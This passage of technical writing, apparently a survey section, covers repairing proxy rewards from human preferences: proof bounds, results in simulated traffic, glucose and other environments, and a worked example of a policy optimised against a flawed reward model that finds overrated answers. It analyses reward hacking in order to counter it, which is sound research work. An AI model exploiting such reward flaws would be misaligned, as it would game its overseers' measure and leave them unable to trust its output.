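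The bound matches, up to constants, an earlier one for a method that learns without a proxy, so the theory doesn't show that starting from a proxy saves labels. The bound also covers a version of the method that sometimes compares other pairs of policies to explore, which the version in the experiments never does. For the tested version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That result requires noiseless preferences over every pair of possible behaviours and a particular way of judging them, and it doesn't bound the number of labels needed.

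The evidence that repairing a proxy saves labels comes from experiments in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering environments. With the same number of preferences, the repaired proxy matched or outperformed rewards learned from scratch, other ways of correcting the proxy, and the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. In every environment except traffic, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary one made the results less stable and lowered the true reward. The preferences were all simulated from the true reward, and each method had only three runs. In the glucose environment, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

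In the opening example, the usefulness of a rating depends on which answer is rated and who rates it. If the company chooses the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers to each question, one expert rating of a chosen answer has a 63% chance of exposing the flaw, and five expert ratings of chosen answers to different questions have a chance of over 99%. With random answers, it takes 10,000 expert ratings to reach 63%. Student ratings of the chosen answers would not help if students make the same mistake as the reward model.

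New labels also improve coverage. If half of the training ratings come from the original answers and half from the optimised policy, each answer is at most twice as likely under that policy as in the training mix. The average squared error on the policy's answers is therefore at most twice the average over the mix, instead of up to k times. This bound is derived here and is exact, but it applies only to the policy that supplied the answers. Retraining changes the score, and the next search may find a different flaw. If the score overrates five unrelated kinds of answer, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the fifth will still turn up in 63% of searches after the company has corrected the other four.
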